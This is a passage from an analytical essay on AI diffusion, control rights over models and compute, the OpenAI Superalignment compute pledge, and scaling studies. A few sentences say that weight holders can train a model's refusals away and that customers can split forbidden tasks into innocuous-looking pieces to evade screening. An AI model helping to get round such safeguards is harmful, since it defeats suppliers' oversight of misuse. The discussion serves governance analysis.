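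Ding attributes the spread to "skill infrastructure", meaning the education and training systems that produce large numbers of competent engineers and the links that carry methods from researchers to ordinary companies. A few brilliant scientists can make a breakthrough, but adapting it to thousands of different workplaces takes many more people with ordinary engineering skills. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) describes the resulting advice to governments, which is to invest in spreading technology through the whole economy because no single country can monopolise a general-purpose technology such as AI.

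Ding concludes that the United States is currently better placed than China to develop these skills in AI, because its computer scientists and AI specialists are more likely to be spread throughout the economy. He concedes that technological forecasting is speculative. The prediction would also be a poor test of his theory, because the United States has an advantage in advanced chips as well, so either skills or chips could explain an American lead. A country with plenty of engineers and few chips, or the reverse, would be a better test.

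Wide adoption also requires compute, so a country that can't buy enough chips to run models for millions of workers may struggle to spread AI, however good its training colleges are. Ding's theory is about growth over decades, but a military or cyber advantage might come from a few government teams with the best model, long before the wider economy adopts AI.

### Different speeds for invention and adoption

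The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects will unfold over decades because they depend on several processes that move at different speeds. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, turning it into a useful product such as a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. According to Jotwell, most of the progress in generative AI had so far been invention.

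In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan adds a stage in which users adapt. For example, language models led to AI code editors, which some people began using to make simple apps for themselves. The later adaptation might be extremely personalized software. He stresses the gap between models and products, because testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

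One example from the essay is a tool made by the health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Those hospitals had access to the tool and some used it, so the failure came between use and immediate result. More skilled staff could not have made such a poor tool work, although they might have noticed the problem sooner.

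Progress at each stage also depends on what happens at the others. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superhuman AI in relative isolation. In the essay, researchers instead learn what to improve from the people who use their products, and those people need time to change their organisations and sometimes the law.

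This is probably the most important disagreement between the two scenarios. Even a laboratory with unlimited chips can't get very far ahead of the economy around it if developers need feedback from users. But if a laboratory can get enough feedback from tasks that a computer can check, slow adoption would delay AI's effects on most people without delaying the development of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, questions whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they don't understate AI's impact.

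Adoption is sometimes fast. Claude's role in Anthropic's own research grew rapidly during 2026, but few organisations share the company's circumstances. Its staff had built the tool, much of the work was code, and the company didn't need a regulator's permission to change how it worked. A hospital has none of these advantages, so Anthropic's experience is better evidence of how fast adoption can be than of how fast it usually will be.

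### Toyama's amplification thesis

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research lab in India, worked on projects that brought computers to poor schools and villages. He concluded that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people already have but can't make up for a lack of them. Good schools could use computers to teach better, but schools with absent teachers mostly ended up with broken computers.

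The simplest version of the thesis is a multiplication:

$$\text{result} = \text{access} \times \text{capacity}$$

Suppose two users have capacities of 1 and 3, and each user's result is their capacity multiplied by their access. With one unit of access each, their results are 1 and 3, a gap of 2. With two units each, their results are 2 and 6, a gap of 4. Both users are better off and have equal access, but the gap has doubled. The stronger user's result is still three times the weaker user's, so inequality has increased if measured by the difference but not by the ratio. The difference may matter more for wages or exam marks, while two companies competing for a market may care about the ratio.

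If the stronger user started with more access, equalising it would narrow the gap. Suppose the stronger user has two units of access and achieves a result of 6, while the weaker user has one unit and achieves 1. Giving the weaker user a second unit raises their result to 2 and reduces the gap from 5 to 4. Toyama's thesis therefore implies that equalising access would leave much of the inequality in place, but not that unequal access is harmless.

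This argument assumes that access multiplies capacity, but the two could combine in other ways. A tool might add the same amount to everyone's work, or it might do the whole task to a certain standard, which helps only people who would otherwise fall below it.

| How access works | Results with one unit of access | Results with two units | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies capacity | 1 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 2 to 4 |
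| Adds to capacity | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 2 to 2 |
| Sets a minimum standard | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 to 1 |

A pocket calculator mostly sets a minimum standard for arithmetic, because people who are bad at sums get the same answers with it as people who are good at them. A spreadsheet tends to amplify skill, because it is much more useful to someone who knows what to calculate. A language model could do either, depending on the task. It might bring a weak writer's letters up to a decent standard while letting an experienced programmer attempt much larger projects. Trials that randomly assign AI tools can measure which effect holds for a given task, so the amplification thesis is best treated as a hypothesis to test separately for each kind of work.

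### Sen on turning resources into what people value

In a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to theories of justice that compare people only by the resources they have, because people differ in how well they can convert the same resource into things they value. He later used the example of a bicycle, which gives transport to someone who can ride it but not to someone whose disability prevents it. Bad roads, or a custom against women cycling, can have the same effect on people who are able to ride.

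Two people with identical AI subscriptions may differ in all these ways. One may write in a language the model handles poorly, or work for an employer who forbids its use. A training course wouldn't remove these obstacles, because they aren't failures of skill. Sen's account covers more than the ordinary meaning of Toyama's "capacity", because other people may be part of what stops a person from using a resource well.

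Sen's point also applies to Sam Altman's proposal to give everyone a share of a future model's compute. People with equal shares still couldn't all do the same things with them. If one person gets three times as much as another from each unit of access, the second person needs three times as much access to get the same results. Extra access can therefore partly make up for being less able to use it, which gives people who share Sen's concerns a reason to care about who gets it. But it can't help someone who is unable to use it at all. Someone who can't read, for example, needs a spoken interface or reading lessons rather than a larger allowance of text.

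Sen was interested in what people have reason to value, which differs from person to person. A retired teacher who uses a model to learn Greek and an accountant who uses it to file more tax returns may be equally able to turn it into something they value. A study that measures only output per hour would record a gain for the accountant but not the teacher.

### Whether complements are a separate cause

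A company can change its skills and routines by hiring people who know how to work with AI or by training its staff. If it can buy what it lacks, money may explain its results better than skill does.

However, in the model that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, a company gives up more and more output the faster it invests in these complements, because its staff can't serve customers and rebuild their own procedures at the same time. This helps explain why a company can't instantly copy a rival's capital, even when it has the money. No single company can buy some of the other complements, such as a national system of technical colleges, and a hospital can't overcome a legal restriction by hiring more staff.

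The objection that complements often appear because access came first is harder to answer. Few people learn to supervise an AI agent before they can use one. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, too, the new technology prompts companies to invest in complements. Access then causes the complements, which cause the result, so it would be a mistake to credit the complements alone. In such cases, the view that complements decide the outcome may only be describing the delay between access and its effects.

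Suppose two companies get the same model on the same day, and one takes two years to reorganise around it while the other takes six. An economist who accurately compares them in the third year will find a large gap and conclude that organisation decides the outcome. By the seventh year the gap will have closed, and an equally accurate comparison will lead another economist to conclude that access was enough.

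The delay matters more when the organisations compete. If the faster company takes the slower one's customers in the meantime, four years may decide which of them survives. Two hospitals that don't compete for patients may end up equally good, although some people will have waited longer for treatment at the slower one. The second view is therefore strongest where firms or countries compete and where the missing complement is an institution that takes decades to build, and weakest where it is a skill that most users pick up in a few months. If AI can teach its users or do the reorganising for them, as some supporters of the compute view expect, more complements will be quick to acquire and the second view will apply less often.

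### Equal access, unequal results

If access decides the outcome, people or firms using the same model should get similar results once they have had time to learn it, and large differences should appear mainly between those with better and worse access. If skills and institutions decide it, large differences should persist among users of the same model.

Unequal results alone don't confirm the second view, because luck also produces them. The results have to follow differences in skill or organisation that a researcher measured *before* access began. Otherwise the researcher can credit whoever did well with high capacity, and no result could disprove the explanation. Toyama's formula is particularly open to this misuse, because for any result and any level of access, one can calculate a capacity that fits.

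A more direct test is to hold access constant and change people's capacity to use the model. A company might train a random half of its staff to use a model they all already have. If the trained half does much better and is still ahead after the others have had a year or two to teach themselves, skill has an effect that access doesn't explain. If the others catch up within a few months, training only sped up gains that access would have produced anyway.

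## The case that the terms of access decide the use

Suppose one hospital downloads an open-weight model to read its scans, while another sends its scans to a supplier that runs the same model. For a year they get equally good results. Then the supplier decides to stop supporting medical diagnosis. The second hospital has to stop or find another supplier, while the first can carry on.

People who hold the third view think this difference often matters more than the quality of the model or the skill of the staff. They think what a user does with a model depends on who kept the right to decide. This is mainly a claim about the link between capability and use in the chain from access to outcome.

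### Residual control rights

The theory comes from economists who wanted to explain why companies buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the difficulty of writing a contract that covers everything. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

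Their example is a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then finds that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to have one. If the printer owns the press, it can refuse, so it can charge more for agreeing.

Suppose a hospital contracts for a model to read scans and later wants it to help decide which patients can go home. If the hospital holds the model's weights, it can decide for itself whether to add this use. If it calls the model over a network and the supplier's rules list only forbidden uses, it can start without asking, but the supplier can then forbid the use by adding it to the list. The right to ban making weapons is a specific right, while the power to rewrite the list is closer to a residual right, which covers whatever the contract leaves open. That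 power is probably worth more than any single ban, because nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology that changes every few months.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership solely as the right to exclude others from an asset. They show that this right alone can change what other people do. In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that only one tycoon, on one yacht, will pay for. The meals would be worth 240 to the tycoon. The yacht also needs a skipper, who is easy to replace. Nobody can write a long-term contract, so the parties bargain only after the chef has learned the cuisine.

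If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs an agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon, and an equal split gives him 80. That is less than the 100 he would spend learning the cuisine, so he doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can hire another skipper and split the 240 equally. The chef gets 120, so he learns the cuisine.

A start-up may never build a product around one supplier's model if it expects the supplier to demand a large share of the profits later. Terms of access can therefore prevent uses that nobody has forbidden.

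However, Grossman and Hart's main model doesn't support the simplest version of the third view. In it, the two sides can renegotiate at no cost once they know what the new use is, so they agree on whatever is worth most to them jointly, whoever owns the asset. Ownership affects how they divide the gains and how much each invests beforehand. If sending patients home sooner is worth 30 to the hospital, and allowing it costs the supplier 10 in legal risk, they will agree on a price between 10 and 30 and the use will go ahead.

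Residual rights directly determine the use only when this kind of bargaining fails, which is probably common with AI. A supplier with millions of customers can't negotiate with each of them, and one that refuses to help build weapons presumably isn't trying to get a better price. A developer that had published its weights could in theory pay people not to misuse them, but it would rarely know whom to pay.

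### What suppliers can see, refuse and withdraw

The forms of access below run from the one that leaves the supplier least control to the one that leaves it most.

| Form of access | What the supplier can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Little beyond downloads | Later models | Nothing already downloaded |
| Sold chips | The buyer and the quantity | Further sales | Support, but not the chips |
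| Rented cluster | The customer, the number of chips and the hours | New or larger rentals | The cluster |
| Model called over a network | Requests and answers | Single requests | The model |
| Supervised access | Requests, answers, the user's identity and purpose | Anything outside an approved project | The model and the user's approval |

A developer that publishes weights can attach a licence that forbids some uses. To enforce it, the developer must find out that somebody broke it and then go to court. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away.

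A chip seller knows its customer but not what the chips compute, and it may lose track of the chips if the customer resells them. Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to keep some control after a sale, including an international register of chips, hardware that would let an authority restrict a chip remotely, and a requirement that several parties agree before a risky training run can go ahead. They say that such proposals vary greatly in readiness and that some still need fundamental research. They also warn that these measures could threaten privacy or leak commercial secrets.

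A cloud provider can see that a customer has rented thousands of chips for three months, which suggests a large training run but doesn't reveal what the model is for. It could learn more by inspecting the customer's data, but customers with trade secrets would probably go elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose monitoring that preserves privacy. If the provider ends the rental, a developer that has saved its half-trained model can resume training on another cluster, if it can find one.

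A supplier that runs the model itself can refuse one request and answer the next. It can do this automatically, by training the model to decline or by screening requests with a second program. But it doesn't see what the customer does with the answers, and a customer may break a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless.

A supplier can't take back answers its model has already given. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Anthropic described this as distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Closing the accounts involved could stop further copying, but MiniMax would keep the answers it already had.

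*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a critique of the theory, points out that Grossman and Hart's successors implicitly assume perfect enforcement of residual rights. In practice, an asset has many attributes, and other people can capture the ones that are expensive to measure or protect. For example, a supplier that charges for a model's answers may be giving away the means to train a rival.

Supervised access reduces this risk. The supplier vets each user, approves a stated purpose and has people check what the user does. Developers have released some models with strong hacking abilities only to selected organisations, partly for this reason. Vetting and checking take staff time, so a supplier can't easily offer supervised access to millions of people.

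Grossman and Hart mostly assume that owning an asset doesn't help anyone learn more about how others use it, because a contract can provide for the same audits. In a footnote they concede that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. With AI it often seems to be one. A company that runs a model can routinely record how it is used, whereas a company that has handed over the weights would have to negotiate for inspections and carry them out on someone else's computers.

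### Three conditions for steering use

A supplier's rule changes what a customer does only if the supplier can observe and refuse the use, and the customer has no equally good substitute. If the supplier can't observe the use, the customer can ignore the rule. If the supplier can observe the use but not refuse it, it can only object. And if the customer can get something just as good elsewhere, it will go there for the forbidden use.

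Suppose a customer values a forbidden use at 30. Switching to a supplier that allows it means rewriting software, retraining staff and perhaps accepting a worse model. If switching costs 20, the customer leaves and is 10 better off. If it costs 50, the customer stays and gives up the use, because leaving would make it 20 worse off.

The supplier enforces its rule equally well in both cases, but prevents the use only in the second. In the first, it merely avoids taking part, which may be enough for a company worried about its reputation or conscience, but not for a government that wants to stop the use altogether.

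The customer might also stay and secretly break the rule. Suppose it gets the full 30 before the supplier can discover the violation. If the supplier does discover it, it cuts the customer off, and the customer has to switch at a cost of 50. With a probability of discovery $p$, breaking the rule gains 30 and costs $50p$ on average, so the customer obeys only if $p$ is above 30/50, or 60%.

| Cost of switching | Probability of discovery needed to deter the customer |
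|---|---|
| 20 | No probability is high enough |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 300 | 10% |

A supplier whose customers depend heavily on it can therefore deter them with patchy monitoring, while a supplier with close rivals gains little even from perfect monitoring. Fines would make customers easier to deter. So would a model that refuses immediately, because the customer would never get the 30.

The supplier also has to be willing to lose the customer. If switching costs the customer 20, it can credibly threaten to leave. A supplier that would lose 40 in profit, but would give up only 10 to prevent the forbidden use, will probably drop the rule. Large customers can impose their own terms on a supplier in this way.

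Substitutes often appear quickly. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones, so a rule about a particular capability may lose much of its effect within a year. A rule about the best model available can last longer, because customers who need the best can't switch without accepting a weaker model.

### What companies do with their own compute

An owner of chips doesn't need a supplier's permission to use them, but somebody still has to decide how to divide them among training, experiments, customers and AI safety research.

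Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and about $2 billion on compute to run models for users. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research, but spread the cost of research over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research for 2024. The estimate leaves out what Microsoft probably spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

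OpenAI rented nearly all of this compute from cloud companies. A company that rents enough compute can evidently make most of the decisions an owner would, at least while the rental lasts.

Denain and Wu found that OpenAI was not unusual in spending only about a tenth of its research and development compute on final training runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research and development compute as MiniMax. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

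The similarity is some evidence against the third view, because it suggests that the needs of AI development limit what managers can choose, but three companies are too few to be sure. Managers may also have more freedom over other choices, such as how much compute to give to safety research, which none of these estimates shows separately.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team ten months later.

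In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, a Fortune report, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work of the team promised this computing power. They said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings.

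According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year when it made the promise, and that its total compute then doubled every year. The table shows the team's share of the total under each reading.

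| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Because the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, the share would shrink as the company grew. OpenAI did grow quickly. Epoch AI puts the company's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion the year before.

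On the last reading, a tiny allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to this one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's sources therefore describe only what the team received, not all the compute OpenAI used on the problem. But OpenAI had called the team its chief bet in basic research. If the company's leaders kept refusing the team's requests when it had received far less than 20%, it is hard to believe they were saving the compute for later.

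Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, publicly supported part of the sources' account when he resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop relayed a similar complaint from a member of the team, who may also have been one of Kahn's sources.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence in the company to win arguments over compute.

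This case supports the third view more clearly than the spending figures do. The team had skilled researchers and worked at a company with an enormous amount of compute, but other people decided how much the team could use. The team still published experiments in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

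A customer with a contract for a fifth of a cluster could have sued for it, but the team had only a public promise, with no agreed way to measure what was promised. Grossman and Hart explain why such promises are hard to make credible. An owner can't commit to interfering only when it should, because its residual rights are the powers that nobody managed to specify in advance.

Hart and Moore's theory also predicts that people who need somebody else's asset to do their work will tend to act partly in the owner's interest, because they will have to bargain with the owner later. A researcher whose next experiment needs a manager's approval has a reason to propose something the manager will like. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since there is no record of the experiments that researchers never proposed.

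### Whether scarcity explains the terms

Supporters of the compute view can reply that a supplier can impose conditions because its customers need something they can't easily get elsewhere. If so, scarcity decides the outcome, and the terms of access are only a result of it.

Hart and Moore's example supports this reply. The skipper's ownership matters because no other yacht is nearby. If a second yacht were available on good terms, the chef and the tycoon could ignore him. The third condition for steering use, the lack of an equal substitute, is also about scarcity.

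AI suppliers seem to have this kind of power now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but Epoch AI had earlier estimated that demand was growing faster than supply. A customer who dislikes one supplier's rules may find that the others have little spare capacity.

But scarcity better explains how much a supplier can demand than what it will demand. One company with a scarce model might forbid its use for surveillance, while another with an equally scarce model might charge police forces a high price for that use. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War was about permitted uses, and a chip shortage would not have settled it for either side.

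The form of access also matters when chips are equally scarce. A company that rents out a scarce chip keeps its power over the customer for as long as the customer needs the chip, while a company that sells the chip loses most of that power at the sale.

Terms of access can even create scarcity. A finished model is easy to copy, so a frontier model is scarce largely because its developer keeps the weights private.

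Changes in a supplier's rules could help show whether the terms of access or the scarcity of compute and models decides the use. If a supplier forbids a use while the supply of compute and rival models stays the same, and customers stop rather than take the work elsewhere, the terms made the difference. If the supplier relaxes the rule as soon as a good rival appears, the rule probably depended on scarcity.

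## Does more compute produce a more capable model?

The compute view depends first on access to compute leading to a more capable model. But a developer may own many chips and get little useful computation out of them, or it may do a huge amount of computation and still end up with a mediocre model. Statistical studies mostly start from the computation that went into each model and look at how good the model turned out to be.

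### What ten times the compute buys

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores for 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, with scores adjusted for guessing. They estimated a model's training compute as six operations for each of its parameters, or weights, and each token of training text. They then fitted this equation, where $y$ is the score:

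$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \text{constant} + 0.79\,\log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 when the score is 50%. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures a company's average advantage from its own techniques, data and engineers, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The model term is the part of the log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

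Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer. For a model that scores 50%, the odds rise from 1 to $e^{0.79}$, or 2.2, and the score rises to 2.2/3.2, or 69%. A second tenfold increase takes the score to 83%, and a third to 91%, so each adds fewer points than the last. The 0.79 has a standard error of 0.19, so the first tenfold increase might take the score anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

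The equation can also be used to express other advantages as amounts of compute. Dividing an advantage in log-odds by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect.

| Advantage | Equivalent in compute | Change in log-odds | Score, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 10× | 0.79 | 69% |
| Methods that spread through the field over the period | 7.5× | 0.69 | 67% |
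| One of a developer's best models for its compute, rather than one of its worst | 41× | 1.27 | 78% |
| Microsoft rather than a small developer | 60.5× | 1.41 | 80% |
| Growth in the top model's compute | about 5,000× | 2.92 | 95% |

The third row compares models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, after removing the average differences between developers and periods. A company can therefore train two models with the same amount of compute and find that one scores 50% and the other 78%. The gap may be partly deliberate, since a model specialised for one task may do poorly on a general exam.

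The developer effects vary widely too. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rule out that they had no advantage, so the study provides little evidence about some of the companies where such an advantage would matter most.

### Why compute explains more at the frontier

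Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models, developers for 14%, and time periods for about 7%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

Mertens and colleagues attribute roughly 80% to 90% of the performance of the best model at any given time to compute. The share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first year of the data, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end.

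Mackie's point about comparisons explains most of the difference between a third and 80–90%. The first figure concerns differences among 809 models, many of which had the same compute. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models descend from only 211 base models, and the study assigns each descendant its base model's amount of training data. Compute therefore can't explain why descendants of the same base model score differently. The frontier figure comes from comparing the best model of 2023 with the best of early 2025. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, far more than any other advantage in the table.

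Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3. On these figures, the extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2 70B's score to about 89%, above GPT-4.5's.

The model term is negative mainly because Llama 2 70B did unusually well for its compute. It scored about twice the 15% that the equation predicts, while GPT-4.5 fell only slightly short of its predicted 90%. But compute may improve scores less at larger scales. Among the larger models of major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 for the smaller ones. At 0.47, compute would explain 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gap between the two models, or about two-thirds.

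The study may also overstate how much compute GPT-4.5 used. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the study uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of these chips would need more than three years to perform that many. If the true figure is a tenth of the estimate, compute contributed 2.1 rather than 2.9, which is still most of the gain.

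Mertens and colleagues recognise that these estimates are very uncertain and repeat the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 is then the top model at the end, and they again find that compute is the main driver. This check is not very reassuring. The contributions they list add up to 1.2, but the table gives a total of 2.5, and the actual rise in log-odds is about 1.8. They also put DeepSeek-V3's compute at 10^25.8, which seems to count all 671 billion of its parameters. The model uses only about 37 billion per token, so the true figure is probably about 18 times lower. That would be only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, enough to explain about 0.5 of the 1.8. The same mistake would make DeepSeek-V3 look much less efficient than it was.

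The coefficient probably also reflects other advantages that come with compute. A company presumably gives its largest training run its best engineers and data, and tests its methods on smaller models first. If a large run fails, the company may never release the model, so the failure won't appear in the dataset. A developer who received the same chips without the engineers and the tests shouldn't expect the full 0.79. Frontier developers plausibly improved their models mainly by using more compute, but the 80–90% figure is much less certain.

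Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a given score fell quickly. Among major developers' models, the first to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro took 10^23.1 operations to train, and the smallest to do so by the end of the study period took 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Including small developers' models, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues find that developer-specific methods ("secret sauce") and shared methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction.

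However, Nvidia made the smaller of those two models, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining it. The 10^21.4 operations seem to cover only the retraining. The 15-billion-parameter model took far more compute, so part of the 50-fold saving was available only to someone who already had a bigger model.

### Compute as a ceiling

If two models with the same compute can score 50% and 78%, it may be more useful to ask how well a model *could* do with that compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this from about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 models that they tested themselves. For each benchmark they fit an S-shaped curve

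$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + b\log_{10} C), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C$ is the compute used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The curve starts near $y_0$, can rise by at most $L$, and rises faster when $b$ is larger. An ordinary regression would put it through the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise it 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above, so about 98% of models end up on or under it.

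The table gives the attainable scores at 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Llama 2 70B used.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Attainable score | Did the curve move over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Little |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Little |
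| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Yes, upwards |

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the curves moved over time by fitting them to models from one period and testing them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. They also tested about 2,400 models released up to March 2026 that were not on the original leaderboard. The best of these mostly stayed under the old curves, except in mathematics.

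After pre-training alone, models sometimes scored lower than rivals trained with less compute. The best scores after further training, which developers use to teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems, rose much more consistently with compute. This supports the idea that compute limits how capable a model can be, and that a developer's methods determine how close it gets to that limit.

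But compute doesn't predict the ceiling very well. Zhang and colleagues compared their curve with a flat line that doesn't vary with compute. When they tested both on later models, the share of models below the flat line was off by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The method also requires $b$ to be zero or positive, so a fitted curve can't show a ceiling that falls as compute grows.

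The ceiling also reflects only what developers have managed so far. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the period they studied, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the rise came from compute, because developers now train small models on far more text. Better training methods probably matter more for mathematics than for knowledge, because a small model can learn a general way to solve equations but has to store each fact individually.

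Compute should therefore look especially important on MMLU-Pro. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their study with MATH Level 5, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, at about three-quarters. The gap in efficiency between a developer's best and worst models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

Mertens and colleagues find a 7.5-fold gain from better methods on MMLU-Pro, while Zhang and colleagues find a stable ceiling. These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues treat everything up to June 2024 as one period and look for changes after it, when essentially all of the gain had already arrived. In the Mertens regression, the period term is 0.70 for late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for mid-2024 to early 2025. Both studies rely heavily on the same leaderboard, so neither independently confirms the other.

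A shortage of training data can also limit how much a model improves with more compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) accounts for limited data in its fitted formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In that formula, if the amount of data is fixed, loss falls as the model grows, reaches a minimum and then rises, even with infinite compute. More data lowers that minimum. Skilled work set a similar limit in the earlier production formula when the elasticity was below 1.

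### Reinforcement learning and other later evidence

The Mertens data end just as developers were using much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as on Grok 3.

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added the ten models they had excluded, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress. Any improvement that comes from compute the study doesn't count shows up as better methods, so this result doesn't mean that compute matters less for reasoning models.

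More reinforcement learning may not make up for weak pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the highest score that each of ten models could eventually reach through reinforcement learning. The estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and differences in pre-training loss explained about 90% of the variation. Each model had only 20 million parameters. Frontier models have thousands of times more, so the result may not apply to them.

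*Singularity-Bench* (2026) more directly compares what developers do with compute, although its developers are AI agents that each train a small model within a time limit. The five best results came from the five runs with the highest useful compute, between 1.1 × 10²⁰ and 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. No other valid run exceeded 6.7 × 10¹⁹.

But the run that used the most compute, by GPT-6.1 Sol, did not produce the best model. Three runs that used between 6.1 × 10¹⁹ and 6.7 × 10¹⁹ operations scored 14.81, 16.31 and 20.67, where lower appears to be better. The best of the three used Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters, and the other two used the more established AdamW.

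The amount of useful compute also depended partly on the agents. GPT-6.1 Sol got the most because it started training early, ran its chips efficiently and left only 197 seconds of its time unused. In a regression, this would appear as an advantage in compute, although it came from using the hardware well.

### xAI's chips

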